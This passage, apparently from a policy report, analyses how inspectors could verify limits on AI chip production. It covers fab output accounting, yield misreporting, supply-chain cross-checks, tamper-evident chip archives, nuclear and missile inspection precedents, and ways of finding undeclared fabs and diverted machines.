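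Lithography machines provide a second count, because they log each wafer and the photomask in use. An 814 mm² die nearly fills the largest area a standard machine can print at once, so each exposure prints one die. If the chip has 60 printed layers, 10,000 wafers need 600,000 passes through the machines and about 38 million exposures. A much higher exposure count for the chip's masks would suggest unreported wafers. The match won't be exact, because fabs strip and reprint some misaligned layers.

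These figures are worth much more if somebody other than the fab can confirm them.

| Figure | Who normally holds it | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers received | Fab | Wafer suppliers' sales records |
| Wafers started and scrapped | Fab | None without inspectors or their instruments |
| Lithography exposures | Fab, from machine logs | Perhaps the machine's maker, through servicing |
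| Dies tested and rejected | Fab or test contractor | The contractor, or the chip's designer |
| Packages assembled | Packager | An independent OSAT, or HBM suppliers |
| Chips shipped | Packager or designer | Buyers, carriers and customs |

The checks are more independent for some companies than for others. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC's advanced packaging has no current rival at a comparable scale or yield, so for many AI chips the packaging count comes from the same company as the die count. Samsung makes logic chips, packages them and produces HBM, so the die, packaging and memory counts could all come from Samsung. The best outside figures for TSMC probably come from memory makers and from designers such as Nvidia, which pay for the wafers and need to know how many chips to expect. If a government controlled the fab, the packager and the designer, foreign suppliers might be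 the only independent source of figures.

### How much a false yield can hide

The wafer count can be perfect and the chip count still wrong, because the number of chips also depends on yield. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. The fab's 10,000 wafers a month therefore carry about 630,000 candidate dies.

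Suppose 60% of them work, but the fab reports 55%:

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Working dies | 378,000 | 346,500 |
| Rejected dies | 252,000 | 283,500 |

Understating yield by five percentage points hides 31,500 working dies a month, even when the counts of wafers, exposures and dies tested all agree. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes for its cost estimates that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. At 31,500 a month, the fab could hide that many in about ten days to just over three months.

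A five-point difference in yield wouldn't look suspicious by itself. Yield varies between wafers and usually improves as engineers learn a process, and foundries guard their figures closely, so outsiders have little to compare a reported yield with. Whether a damaged die counts as working also depends on what the chipmaker plans to sell, since it can switch off the die's faulty units and sell it as a slower model.

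### Narrowing the gap

Inspectors would naturally start with the test records, which include a map of each wafer showing the result for each of its 63 positions. Real defects tend to cluster, become more common near the wafer's edge, or appear in the same place on every wafer because of a flaw in a mask. Inspectors could compare the maps with measurements from earlier steps and look for failures that had no apparent cause. They would also have to check the test programme, since its limits determine which dies pass.

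Requiring the fab to keep rejected dies in a sealed store would help even more, because inspectors could retest some at random. In the example, one in nine of the reported rejects works, so a sample of 26 would have a 95% chance of including a good one. If someone had already removed the good dies, the store would be 31,500 dies short. Inspectors could then watch the fab destroy the rejects, much as Baker proposes for AI chips at the end of their lives.

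Inspectors can check a fab's reported output against deliveries of HBM, which comes from outside the fab. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so the 346,500 reported chips would need about 1.73 million stacks a month. The hidden dies would need another 157,500, or 9%. Packagers damage some stacks during assembly, but they would struggle to explain losses of 9%. The check is weaker if someone has a stockpile of memory, and it works only if inspectors know where the rest of the suppliers' HBM went.

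Packaging capacity sets a looser limit. If the declared packaging lines can assemble 360,000 of these chips a month, they have room for only 13,500 more than the fab reported. The fab would have to store the other hidden dies or send them to another packager.

If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a set of notes to a draft treaty article, suggests monitoring HBM production, logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly together. That seems right, because a false yield figure would then have to agree with the records of several companies. Even if inspectors could match memory to chips within 2%, the margin of error would still be about 7,000 chips a month, or 83,000 a year. The yearly figure is within Baker's range for a serious violation.

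### Inspecting the site

All of these accounts could agree and still be wrong if the fab had machines that inspectors didn't know about. Baker therefore treats undeclared machines at a declared fab as a separate problem from under-reported production. He describes ways to detect both, mostly borrowed from nuclear inspections, but says he is showing what is possible, not recommending policy.

To detect under-reported production, inspectors would install instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supplies. A sensor could count the wafers passing through a machine without recording the patterns on them, which might make fabs more willing to accept it. Inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases of materials with its reported output and monitor what leaves the site.

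To find undeclared machines, inspectors would walk through the fab and compare the equipment with the declared list. They would also use what nuclear inspectors call design information verification, in which the operator hands over its floor plans and inspectors check them during and after construction by eye, with simple measuring tools and with satellite images. Nuclear inspectors sometimes also use equipment that can detect nearby underground rooms or changes to a room. Purchase records could reveal a machine that isn't on the list, and guards at the gates could look for machine parts coming in.

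The layout check matters because a fab's legal boundary may not match how it operates. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs in China. The two effectively operate as one plant, but US rules treated them as separate. An inspector who checked only one building could see unfinished wafers leave without knowing what happened to them.

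Wasil and colleagues suggest a cruder check, in which inspectors estimate a site's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. Suppose a chip needs 20 passes through an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the type that prints the finest layers. If one machine prints 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, it can handle about 4,400 wafers a month. A fab with five such machines could make up to about 22,000. That is more than double the 10,000 in the example, so inspectors using this limit would catch only a very large lie, unless they also knew what else the machines had been printing.

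Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year, assuming strong political support. These measures include inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews. The rating seems optimistic for the accounting described here. Inspectors could probably count machines within a year, but agreeing on instruments inside a working fab and learning to interpret their data would likely take longer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that inspections could enforce either a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs.

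The cost of inspections is also uncertain. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same share of the world economy as nuclear inspections do, but the estimate assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without stopping production. A full inventory at a large nuclear site can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and the site often has to shut down. Advanced fabs run day and night, and Baker acknowledges that inspections could cost much more if fabs had to stop.

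### Lessons from missile and nuclear inspections

The best-known precedent for monitoring a factory's exits comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains that the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants. The Americans went to a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets to a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

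According to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the American inspectors patrolled a 4.7 km perimeter and checked every road vehicle and rail car that left the plant. They did not go inside. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the American presence under the INF Treaty lasted thirteen years. Under a later treaty, certain missiles leaving Votkinsk also carried a unique identifier for the monitors to record, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

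Even so, the two sides disagreed about inspection equipment. The Americans wanted to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to see whether a missile inside a rail car was a banned type. In March 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1990) described an American protest about the machine as probably the highest-level complaint yet under the treaty. The two governments soon agreed on changes to the procedure, and FAS reports that the machine was working by the end of the month, about 21 months after monitoring began.

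Chips are much harder to check for than missiles. The 31,500 hidden dies in the example would take up about 20 litres and weigh under 50 kg. A missile inspector could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but a fab inspector would have to consider almost every box and bag. A fab also legally ships the same kind of chip every day, so seeing an AI chip leave would not show that anything was wrong. Guards at the gate could still check whether a shipment matched its paperwork.

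Nuclear accounting is closer to what a fab inspector would do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their reports with measurements, cameras and seals. Baker points out that such reports help even if a state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

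Baker found no case in which a state diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but never did. However, few states seem to have tried, so this is only modest evidence that inspectors would catch a state that did.

Nuclear material is also physically easier to inspect than chips. Uranium gives off radiation, and enriching it can leave particles that inspectors collect with a cloth. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Unlike uranium, chips are also removed from the accounts when they fail a test. An inspector can check an operator's figure for uranium by weighing it again, but a working die weighs the same as a failed one, so checking a reported failure means retesting the die. It helps chip inspectors that far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can handle nuclear material.

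Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspection rules for chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while some senior AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap is probably smaller for the process engineers that a fab inspectorate would need, but the companies most likely to hire them away would be the ones they inspect.

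### Chip identifiers and a tamper-evident archive

Totals can show that chips are missing, but not which ones. ECIDs could help identify them. For example, an inspector could look up a working chip's ECID and find that the fab had reported that die as scrap. Even one such chip would be strong evidence of a false record, but the evidence would be much weaker if the fab could have edited its archive after the chip turned up.

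In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya proposes a cheap way to reveal such edits. TSMC would build a Merkle tree, which reduces a large set of records to a single hash. With four chips, it would work like this:

1. TSMC hashes the record of each chip, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
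3. It hashes those two results together to get the root: R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).
4. It publishes R and keeps the chip records private. Whenever it adds a batch, it publishes a new root without disclosing the batch's size.
5. If an inspector later asks about chip 3, TSMC provides that chip's record along with h₄ and h₁₂. The inspector recalculates the root and compares it with the published one.

If TSMC or a rogue employee later changed any record, the root would no longer match the published one. The proof stays small as the archive grows. For a million chips, the inspector needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. TSMC should also add a secret random number to each record, because ECIDs follow a pattern and someone could otherwise guess the records of neighbouring chips and check the guesses against their hashes. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates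 that secure websites, already uses Merkle trees.

Cankaya worries most about insiders tampering with production records. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2 nm process. Someone with that kind of access might also be able to alter the records. He wants TSMC to publish the first root soon, because an archive fixed before a dispute is more credible than one that appears during it.

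An industry standard, IEEE 1149.1-2013, defines the ECID, and an inspector can read it through a test port on the circuit board without opening the package. Cankaya's claim about TSMC's archive is an inference, and he cites no TSMC document for it. He writes in one place that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood" and in another that it "most definitely" does. TSMC probably keeps detailed production records, since it needs them to trace faults. It is less certain that TSMC has a complete list of ECIDs, because an outside contractor or the chip's designer may have run the tests and kept some of the results.

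A published root would prove that a set of records existed by a certain date and had not changed since, but not that the records were true or complete. If TSMC never entered a chip, or entered a working die as scrap, the root would preserve the error. Cankaya considers a false original record "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That's a fair argument for chips TSMC has already made, but it's much weaker for chips made after a production limit takes effect, when a fab would have an obvious reason to leave some out.

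TSMC could reduce this problem by committing to every position on every wafer, including the dies that failed. Each H100 wafer would then need 63 entries, and a missing die would leave a gap. Inspectors would still have to compare the archive with the numbers of blank wafers and lithography exposures, because leaving out an entire wafer would not create a gap.

The archive also wouldn't show where a chip ended up. TSMC's counts for the Sophgo order could have been accurate even though Huawei got the dies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each company in the supply chain document every transfer, and Cankaya cites a scheme in which each company would also sign the ECID when it passed the chip on. At SEMICON West in 2025, Prabhu Jayanna of AMD called for similar records from wafer to distribution, with outside audits. SEMI presents this as an industry goal, which isn't evidence that companies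 keep such records now.

An older proposal, *Fab Forensics* by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, would put part of the production record on the chip itself. Security modules in the computers that prepare layouts and masks at a fab would log who changed the design, where and when, and link the entries with hashes. The fab would then put the final hash on the chip, either as a tiny pattern in an unused area or in a register that an inspector could read through a pin. A fuller version of the record includes a serial number for the production run, so an inspector could trace a stray chip to a fab and a run.

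Bloom and colleagues list unauthorised extra production among the threats, but their scheme would do little to measure it. The log stops when the fab prints the masks, and every chip from the same run carries the same number, so neither shows how many chips the fab made. They also trust the fab's owner and worry only about dishonest employees, whereas an inspector would have to consider that the owner might have ordered the extra chips.

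## Finding undeclared fabs

Output accounts cover only declared fabs, so investigators have to find an undeclared fab before they can check it. They can look for its effects on its surroundings and for purchases made for it. No international body does this today. Intelligence agencies, export-control officials, analysts and journalists each do some of the work, mostly to find out what China is building.

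### What a fab looks like from outside

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, gives an idea of how much there is to detect. Construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024. TSMC planned for the fab to process about 20,000 wafers a month. Published figures suggest that it draws roughly 120 MW day and night and needs about 18 million litres of water a day before recycling. The site employs around 3,000 people.

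A fab's main building holds a cleanroom, where fans continuously push air through filters and heavy foundations damp vibration. The surrounding site has a plant that separates nitrogen from air, tanks of acids and solvents, scrubbers for the exhaust, and a treatment works for the waste water. A satellite can photograph much of this before the roof goes on.

| Sign | How an outsider could observe it | Where else it occurs |
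|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom construction | Satellite images, permits, specialist builders | Display factories, older fabs, some drug plants |
| Electricity | Substations, grid data, heat | Data centres, most heavy industry |
| Water | Permits, treatment works, discharge | Display factories, older fabs, some data centres |
| Gases and chemicals | Tanks, gas plants, suppliers' deliveries | Display and solar-cell factories, older fabs |
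| Lithography and other machines | Makers' sales records, customs data | Older fabs share many types, but not EUV |
| Spare parts and servicing | Parts orders, engineers' visits | Any fab with the same machines |
| Specialist staff | Recruitment, travel, patents | Older fabs, machine makers, research institutes |

A data centre has the same power demand and steady heat as a fab, but it doesn't need acid tanks or a nitrogen plant. A display factory has cleanrooms, gases and lithography machines, but its machines are different because it works on sheets of glass that can be metres across. Older fabs are the hardest to rule out, because from above, a plant making 28 nm chips for cars can look just like one making 7 nm AI chips.

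Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies could use satellite images to look for new fabs within a year. They also warn that data centres may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and the same problem applies to fabs. Geophysical methods can detect underground construction, but they may not show what it is for.

### How small a useful fab could be

A secret fab need not be anywhere near the size of TSMC's. Suppose a state wants 100,000 working dies a year, each the size of an H100. That is the top of the range that Baker treats as a serious violation. Each wafer carries 63 candidate dies, and 30% of them work, which is a poor yield but plausible for a difficult process:

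100,000 ÷ (63 × 0.30) ≈ 5,300 wafers a year, or about 440 a month

This is about 2% of the planned output of the Arizona fab. The figure depends heavily on yield and on how many chips the state needs:

| Working dies a year | Wafers a month at 10% yield | At 30% yield | At 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 132 | 44 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 1,320 | 440 | 220 |

If each processor combined two dies, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, 100,000 dies would make only 50,000 processors.

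The fab would use too little material for anyone to notice in the totals for a large industrial country. Its 440 wafers a month would fit in 18 boxes of 25. If the chip had 20 layers printed with EUV light, and each coating of photoresist (the light-sensitive liquid that takes the pattern) used 2 ml, the fab would need about 18 litres of it a month.

Machines can't be scaled down in the same way. One EUV machine that prints 150 wafers an hour could do this work in 59 hours a month, but the fab would still have to buy the whole machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives the price as about $250 million and the weight of the most advanced model as 180 tons. The fab would also need machines for etching, deposition, implantation, polishing, cleaning and measurement, often several of each because different materials need separate equipment. Rapidus,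 a Japanese company developing a 2 nm process, had installed more than 200 machines by mid-2025, when it was making only prototypes.

Electricity falls in between. Two per cent of the Arizona fab's demand would be under 3 MW, but the air filters run all the time and many machines use nearly as much power idle as working, so 10 to 20 MW is a better guess. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. Investigators who searched by power demand alone would get a very long list of sites, even without counting factories.

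Such a fab would be inefficient, but a state could perhaps afford it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), SMIC bought 180 machines from the US company Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, or $7.8 million each. Two hundred machines at that price, plus one EUV machine, would cost about $1.8 billion. If the fab made 500,000 working dies over five years, that would be $3,600 a die. The true cost would be higher, since this leaves out the building, staff and materials, and some of SMIC's machines were probably for older processes. Even at three times the cost, a die would be much cheaper than an accelerator that sells for $30,000.

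So a satellite search would probably not single out a fab this small, and monitoring bulk materials almost certainly wouldn't. Buying a couple of hundred specialised machines is much harder to hide, if someone is tracking them.

### The claim that secret production would be very hard

Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. Their main reason is that the supply chain is narrow. They count fewer than 20 fabs necessary for AI chips, and these depend on a handful of suppliers, above all for EUV machines. They think tracking such machines would likely make it feasible to prevent covert production for years.

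The claim about secret supply chains is a short note in a table of feasibility ratings, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of those ratings. The ratings also assume that governments respond to AI risks as strongly as the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The claim covers only building a whole supply chain in secret, which is a much bigger job than hiding one fab, and a state that already owns the machines only has to hide the fab. Scher and Thiergart also worry that someone could find a different way to produce chips, especially with help from highly capable AI systems.

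In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also want states to track EUV machines and specialised materials so that they can identify every relevant fab. They consider this important for many possible AI agreements, but they cover it in one paragraph and refer readers to other work. They are more cautious about what a state can learn without the other side's cooperation. Security practices change, so spying that works one year may fail the next. A government that discovers a violation may also keep it secret, because publishing the evidence could expose its source.

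They also point out that negative claims are especially hard to verify. Even an honest state can't easily show inspectors that it has no fabs beyond those it has declared. Tracking machines helps, because a state that can account for every machine it has bought has strong evidence that it has no other fabs. This works only if someone keeps count of that kind of machine.

### Converting an older fab

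An older fab would be a good place for secret production. It already has a cleanroom, power supply and gas plant, and nobody would be surprised to see engineers going in. It may not need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* explains that Chinese 7 nm processes use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which expose each wafer several times to create the fine structures. A fab may already own suitable DUV machines for its 28 nm chips. If it makes 40,000 wafers a month, secretly making another 440 would raise its output by about 1%.

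Converting a fab would still leave traces. Repeated exposures require more etching and deposition, so the fab would probably order more machines for those steps, along with better measuring equipment. It would also need more photomasks for each chip design and engineers who had worked on advanced processes. Honest companies do all of this when they upgrade a plant, so these signs would not prove that a fab was secretly making AI chips.

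Scher and Thiergart's claim is weakest for converted fabs, because the owner would have little left to build. However, conversion is a problem mainly if an agreement covers only the fabs that make advanced chips when it starts. The agreement could instead require states to declare every fab that has the more capable DUV machines, whatever it makes now. Inspectors could then look for hidden output as they would at any declared fab. But states would have to declare far more plants than the 20 or so that make AI chips today, and many of the owners would have nothing to do with AI.

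### Domestically made machines

Foreign sales records become less useful once a state can build its own chipmaking machines. China is working on this, and its most difficult project was secret. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes all commercial EUV machines, had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips, so the case is evidence only about hiding a machine, which is easier than hiding a fab.

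The project hid recruits' identities from colleagues as well as foreigners. One recruit received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, yet it stayed out of the news for most of a year after the team completed it in early 2025. The wider effort had been running for about six years. The project became public because two people who knew about it described it to Reuters, and others confirmed parts of their account. Western intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

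Some traces had been public all along. Huawei recruiters had approached ASML employees since at least 2020. A team led by ASML's former head of light-source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. An analyst could have concluded from these traces that China was working hard on EUV, but not that it had a machine running. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He could still be right about a machine fit for mass production. The government aims for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic.

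The project still depended on foreign parts. According to Reuters' sources, the team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer's identity. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and it struggled to get optics as good as those that Zeiss supplies to ASML. Regulators who tracked key components could therefore get some warning even after a state stopped buying complete machines. This would probably help for several years, but less so as domestic suppliers improved.

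Copying also makes sales records harder to interpret, because a machine missing from known fabs may have been taken apart to be copied rather than installed in an undeclared fab. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking machines, some to use in its own fabs and some to take apart and replicate.

### The Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen

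Several chip plants went up in the suburbs of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, with little official information about who would use them. Construction of three in the Guanlan district began in 2022. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Huawei was behind all three, and that it ran one itself, making 7 nm chips for phones and AI, while SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the others. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* lists the newspaper's evidence as several people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites, and satellite images.

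The buildings are enormous and nobody hid them, but foreign governments and machine suppliers couldn't easily tell who controlled the plants or what they would make. This mattered because Huawei is on the US Entity List, while a new company with no obvious connection to it could buy restricted goods more easily. According to heise, rumours that Huawei was involved in five fabs emerged in 2023, about a year after work began at Guanlan. The detailed public account took about three years to appear.

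Official company records would have misled anyone investigating SiCarrier. *China's Chip Cities* (sinocities) notes that the Chinese registry shows the company as wholly owned by an investment company belonging to the city. But the US Commerce Department's listing of SiCarrier includes the alias "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department", so the US government presumably had better evidence than the registry.

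The identification may also have been partly wrong. DIGITIMES reports, citing its sources, that the plant the newspaper attributed to Huawei was more likely SwaySure's. It counts another nine fabs at three related companies. Satellite images show where a plant is and how fast it grew, but not who runs it or whether it makes covered chips. A teardown of the chips might settle the second point.

Guanlan was also fairly easy to investigate because reporters could travel to the area and commercial satellites had photographed it before and after construction. If a state put a small fab on a military base, outsiders would have much less evidence, but the builders and machine suppliers would still know that something was there.

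### Diverted machines

Investigators can also trace chipmaking machines to the fab. The BIS order on Applied Materials describes one way that restricted machines reached SMIC without a licence. The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. In September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC. The company then moved final assembly and testing for SMIC's orders from Massachusetts to South Korea. It made 54 shipments from there between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more, worth about $126 million in total.

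Applied Materials had concluded that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products outside US rules. BIS disagreed, and in 2026 the company admitted the violations and agreed to pay $252.5 million. How far the company meant to deceive anyone is debatable. The order repeatedly calls its reading of the law mistaken, but Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) says that BIS cited evidence of active evasion. Reuters journalists Freifeld and Ward report that, according to the company, the Justice Department and the securities regulator had closed their related investigations.

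In this case, BIS knew where SMIC's plants were. It had received licence applications for the same kind of machine, but it received none for the shipments from South Korea, which continued for about 15 months. It is unclear what first alerted investigators, but the published case draws heavily on the supplier's internal documents. These describe an automatic block on shipments to SMIC, which staff overrode by hand whenever an order met the supplier's checklist. The supplier therefore had a record of every shipment from the beginning. If it had been required to report all deliveries to chip plants, including those it thought were exempt, BIS could have seen the pattern in 2021.

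The documents also support the argument that a fab needs a complete set of machines. SMIC told Applied Materials that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding its Beijing operation. An undeclared fab with an excellent lithography machine could also be held up by a lack of less well-known equipment, so investigators can watch for more than one kind of purchase.

### What known cases leave out

These cases can't show how often detection succeeds, because the number of undiscovered fabs is unknown. They are also a skewed sample. All three involve China, which chip analysts watch more closely than any other country, and in two of them insiders talked to journalists. Projects with more loyal staff may have stayed hidden. Intelligence agencies may also know of sites they have not made public.

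The search for AI data centres is a useful comparison because the total number of chips is roughly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch found the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. It looked only for large and visible sites, so a government with spies and better satellites would surely do better. Still, the gap suggests that sales records are a better starting point than satellite images.

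Machine sales could provide the same kind of total for fabs, which a satellite search could not. If ASML had delivered 300 EUV machines and inspectors had seen 298, the inspectors would know that two were missing, even if they had no idea where to look.

### Tracking the machines

A register of EUV machines is one of the more practical proposals for controlling AI chips, because only one company, ASML, makes the machines and each is the size of a school bus. ASML would list the serial number, buyer and address of every machine it had delivered. Inspectors would visit each machine, and its owner would have to report moving it, selling it or dismantling it for parts. When a machine reached the end of its life, inspectors would watch the owner destroy the important components.

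A register of DUV machines would take much more work. ASML, Nikon and Canon have sold them for decades, and many have changed hands. Reuters found that auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. The register would start with gaps, so a missing machine would often mean only that an old record was wrong. It might be best to begin with the newer models that can make advanced chips and accept that some machines will never be found.

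Governments already collect part of the information through export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for many advanced chipmaking machines sent to China. US citizens and companies also need a licence to support advanced fabs there, including by servicing machines. In December 2024, the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made machines but exempted countries with similar rules, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them for its more capable DUV machines in September 2023 and for older models a year later. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

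Governments learn from licence applications who wants a machine and where it will go. But they designed these rules to stop certain sales, and none appears to require a worldwide register of machines. The rules produce little information about sales between allied countries, and foreign officials can do little about machines transferred within China. The Applied Materials settlement goes slightly further for one supplier by requiring two annual audits of the company's dealings in chipmaking equipment with China, including transfers within the country. The company must give BIS the first report by July 2027, but the audits are internal.

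Advanced chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, and their makers often keep engineers at customers' fabs. Cutting off parts and engineers should reduce a fab's output, perhaps severely, but it also removes some of the few outsiders who see inside the plant and know what its machines can do. A ban on servicing makes sense if the aim is to hold back a known fab, but an inspectorate trying to keep track of machines would do better to allow servicing on condition that the engineers confirm each machine's serial number and location.

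Orders for parts might also reveal a machine that has disappeared from the register. An order for a part that fits only a model the buyer has supposedly scrapped would be an excellent lead. Stockpiles and second-hand parts weaken this check, though probably not forever, because some components wear out quickly and only one or two companies make them.

### Suppliers and insiders

Suppliers of materials could report unusual customers instead of unusual quantities. Only a few companies, mostly Japanese, make the photoresist that EUV needs, and they know their customers. Photoresist also has a limited shelf life, so a fab would have to keep buying it. An order from a company with no known EUV machine would be worth reporting. For ordinary gases and acids, supplier reports would mostly be false alarms. Scher and Thiergart think tracking materials and components would take one to three years to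 set up, and they doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

People who work on a secret fab are the other main source, but opinions differ on how far to rely on them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to secret AI or chip projects. Harack and colleagues think monitoring such people is probably infeasible. They also think whistleblowing is severely limited when the stakes are high, since a state can hire only loyal people and keep witnesses away from inspectors. Scher co-wrote both reports, though the second report's authors don't all agree with every claim in it.

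A rough calculation shows why they could both have a point. If n people know the secret and each has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within t years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each of 500 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of reporting the plant, the chance that at least one does so is 39% in the first year and 92% within five years. If only 50 people know what the plant is for, the five-year figure falls to 22%. The formula assumes that people decide independently, but fear and loyalty affect a whole workforce at once. Reuters' sources said that Huawei kept its chip teams isolated from one another, so few employees understood the scope of the work. A fab is harder to divide up than a research project because hundreds of engineers can see which machines they are running, but they may not know that the fab is undeclared.

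The foreign employees of suppliers may be easier to reach than the fab's own staff. They live in countries where they can speak to the authorities, and some of them know where the machines went. The US Treasury already pays for tips about sanctions violations, and its awards can also cover related export-control cases. An international agreement could offer similar rewards and protect informants and their families. A tip would rarely be enough for an accusation, but it might give inspectors an address, which would be very useful if they have the right to go there.

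## Obtaining company records and knowing their limits

A tip or a missing machine may give investigators a lead, but they usually need company records to follow it up. When TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor, for instance, it took TSMC's files to connect the die to Sophgo's order. A chip passes through many companies before it reaches a data centre. Each keeps records mostly to run its plant and get paid, and no company or government has all of them.

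### Who holds which records

| Holder | Useful records | Who can compel them | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Source files, foundry orders, first buyers | Home government (BIS for US firms such as Nvidia) | Later owners |
| Design-software vendor | Licences, users, support requests | Mainly BIS, since the largest vendors operate in the US | The chip's purpose, copied software |
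| Mask maker | Layer patterns, die size, plates delivered | Home government | Number of chips printed, masks that foundries make themselves |
| Foundry | Wafers, test results, shipments | Home government, and BIS through access to US technology | Final product and user |
| Memory maker | HBM sales by customer | South Korea or the US | The processor beside each stack |
| OSAT | Dies received, packages shipped | Home government, and BIS through its approved list | Dies that went elsewhere |
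| Distributor | Invoices, delivery addresses | Government where it trades | Resale, the buyer's real owner |
| Server maker | Serial numbers, configurations, customers | Home government | Where servers go after delivery |
| Customs | Sender, recipient, value, weight | Its own government | Chip model, transfers within a country |

Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official at BIS, told the Senate that the bureau could issue administrative subpoenas, inspect goods with both civilian and military uses anywhere in the United States, and detain shipments. A subpoena has much less force against a company with no American office, so BIS depends on the company's need for US technology. This works well on a foundry such as TSMC, whose annual report warns that it could lose import or export permits if it fails to answer the authorities' requests for documents in time. It works less well on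 a small trading company that expects to close next year, because that company has far less to lose.

Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) advises exporters to keep records for at least five years. A regulator who first becomes suspicious after that may find that a company has lawfully discarded the evidence.

### How much a foundry can see

In its annual report for 2024, TSMC wrote that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses products containing its chips and how. It said it therefore couldn't fully ensure that nobody, including its own business partners, would divert them.

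A second limit is that a foundry may be unable to independently verify the specific functions or performance that determine whether some chips are export-controlled. TSMC says this in its latest annual report, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026).

TSMC has an obvious interest in this position, since it could face a large penalty over the Sophgo order. Its point about final users is still convincing, because a foundry delivers to a designer or a packager, and the servers that will use the chips may not be built for months. Its point about performance is only partly convincing, because the foundry can still estimate the transistor count. TSMC could trace a suspicious die to the customer that ordered it, but it had apparently not foreseen Huawei's involvement, so its records seem much more useful for tracing chips after the fact than for predicting diversion.

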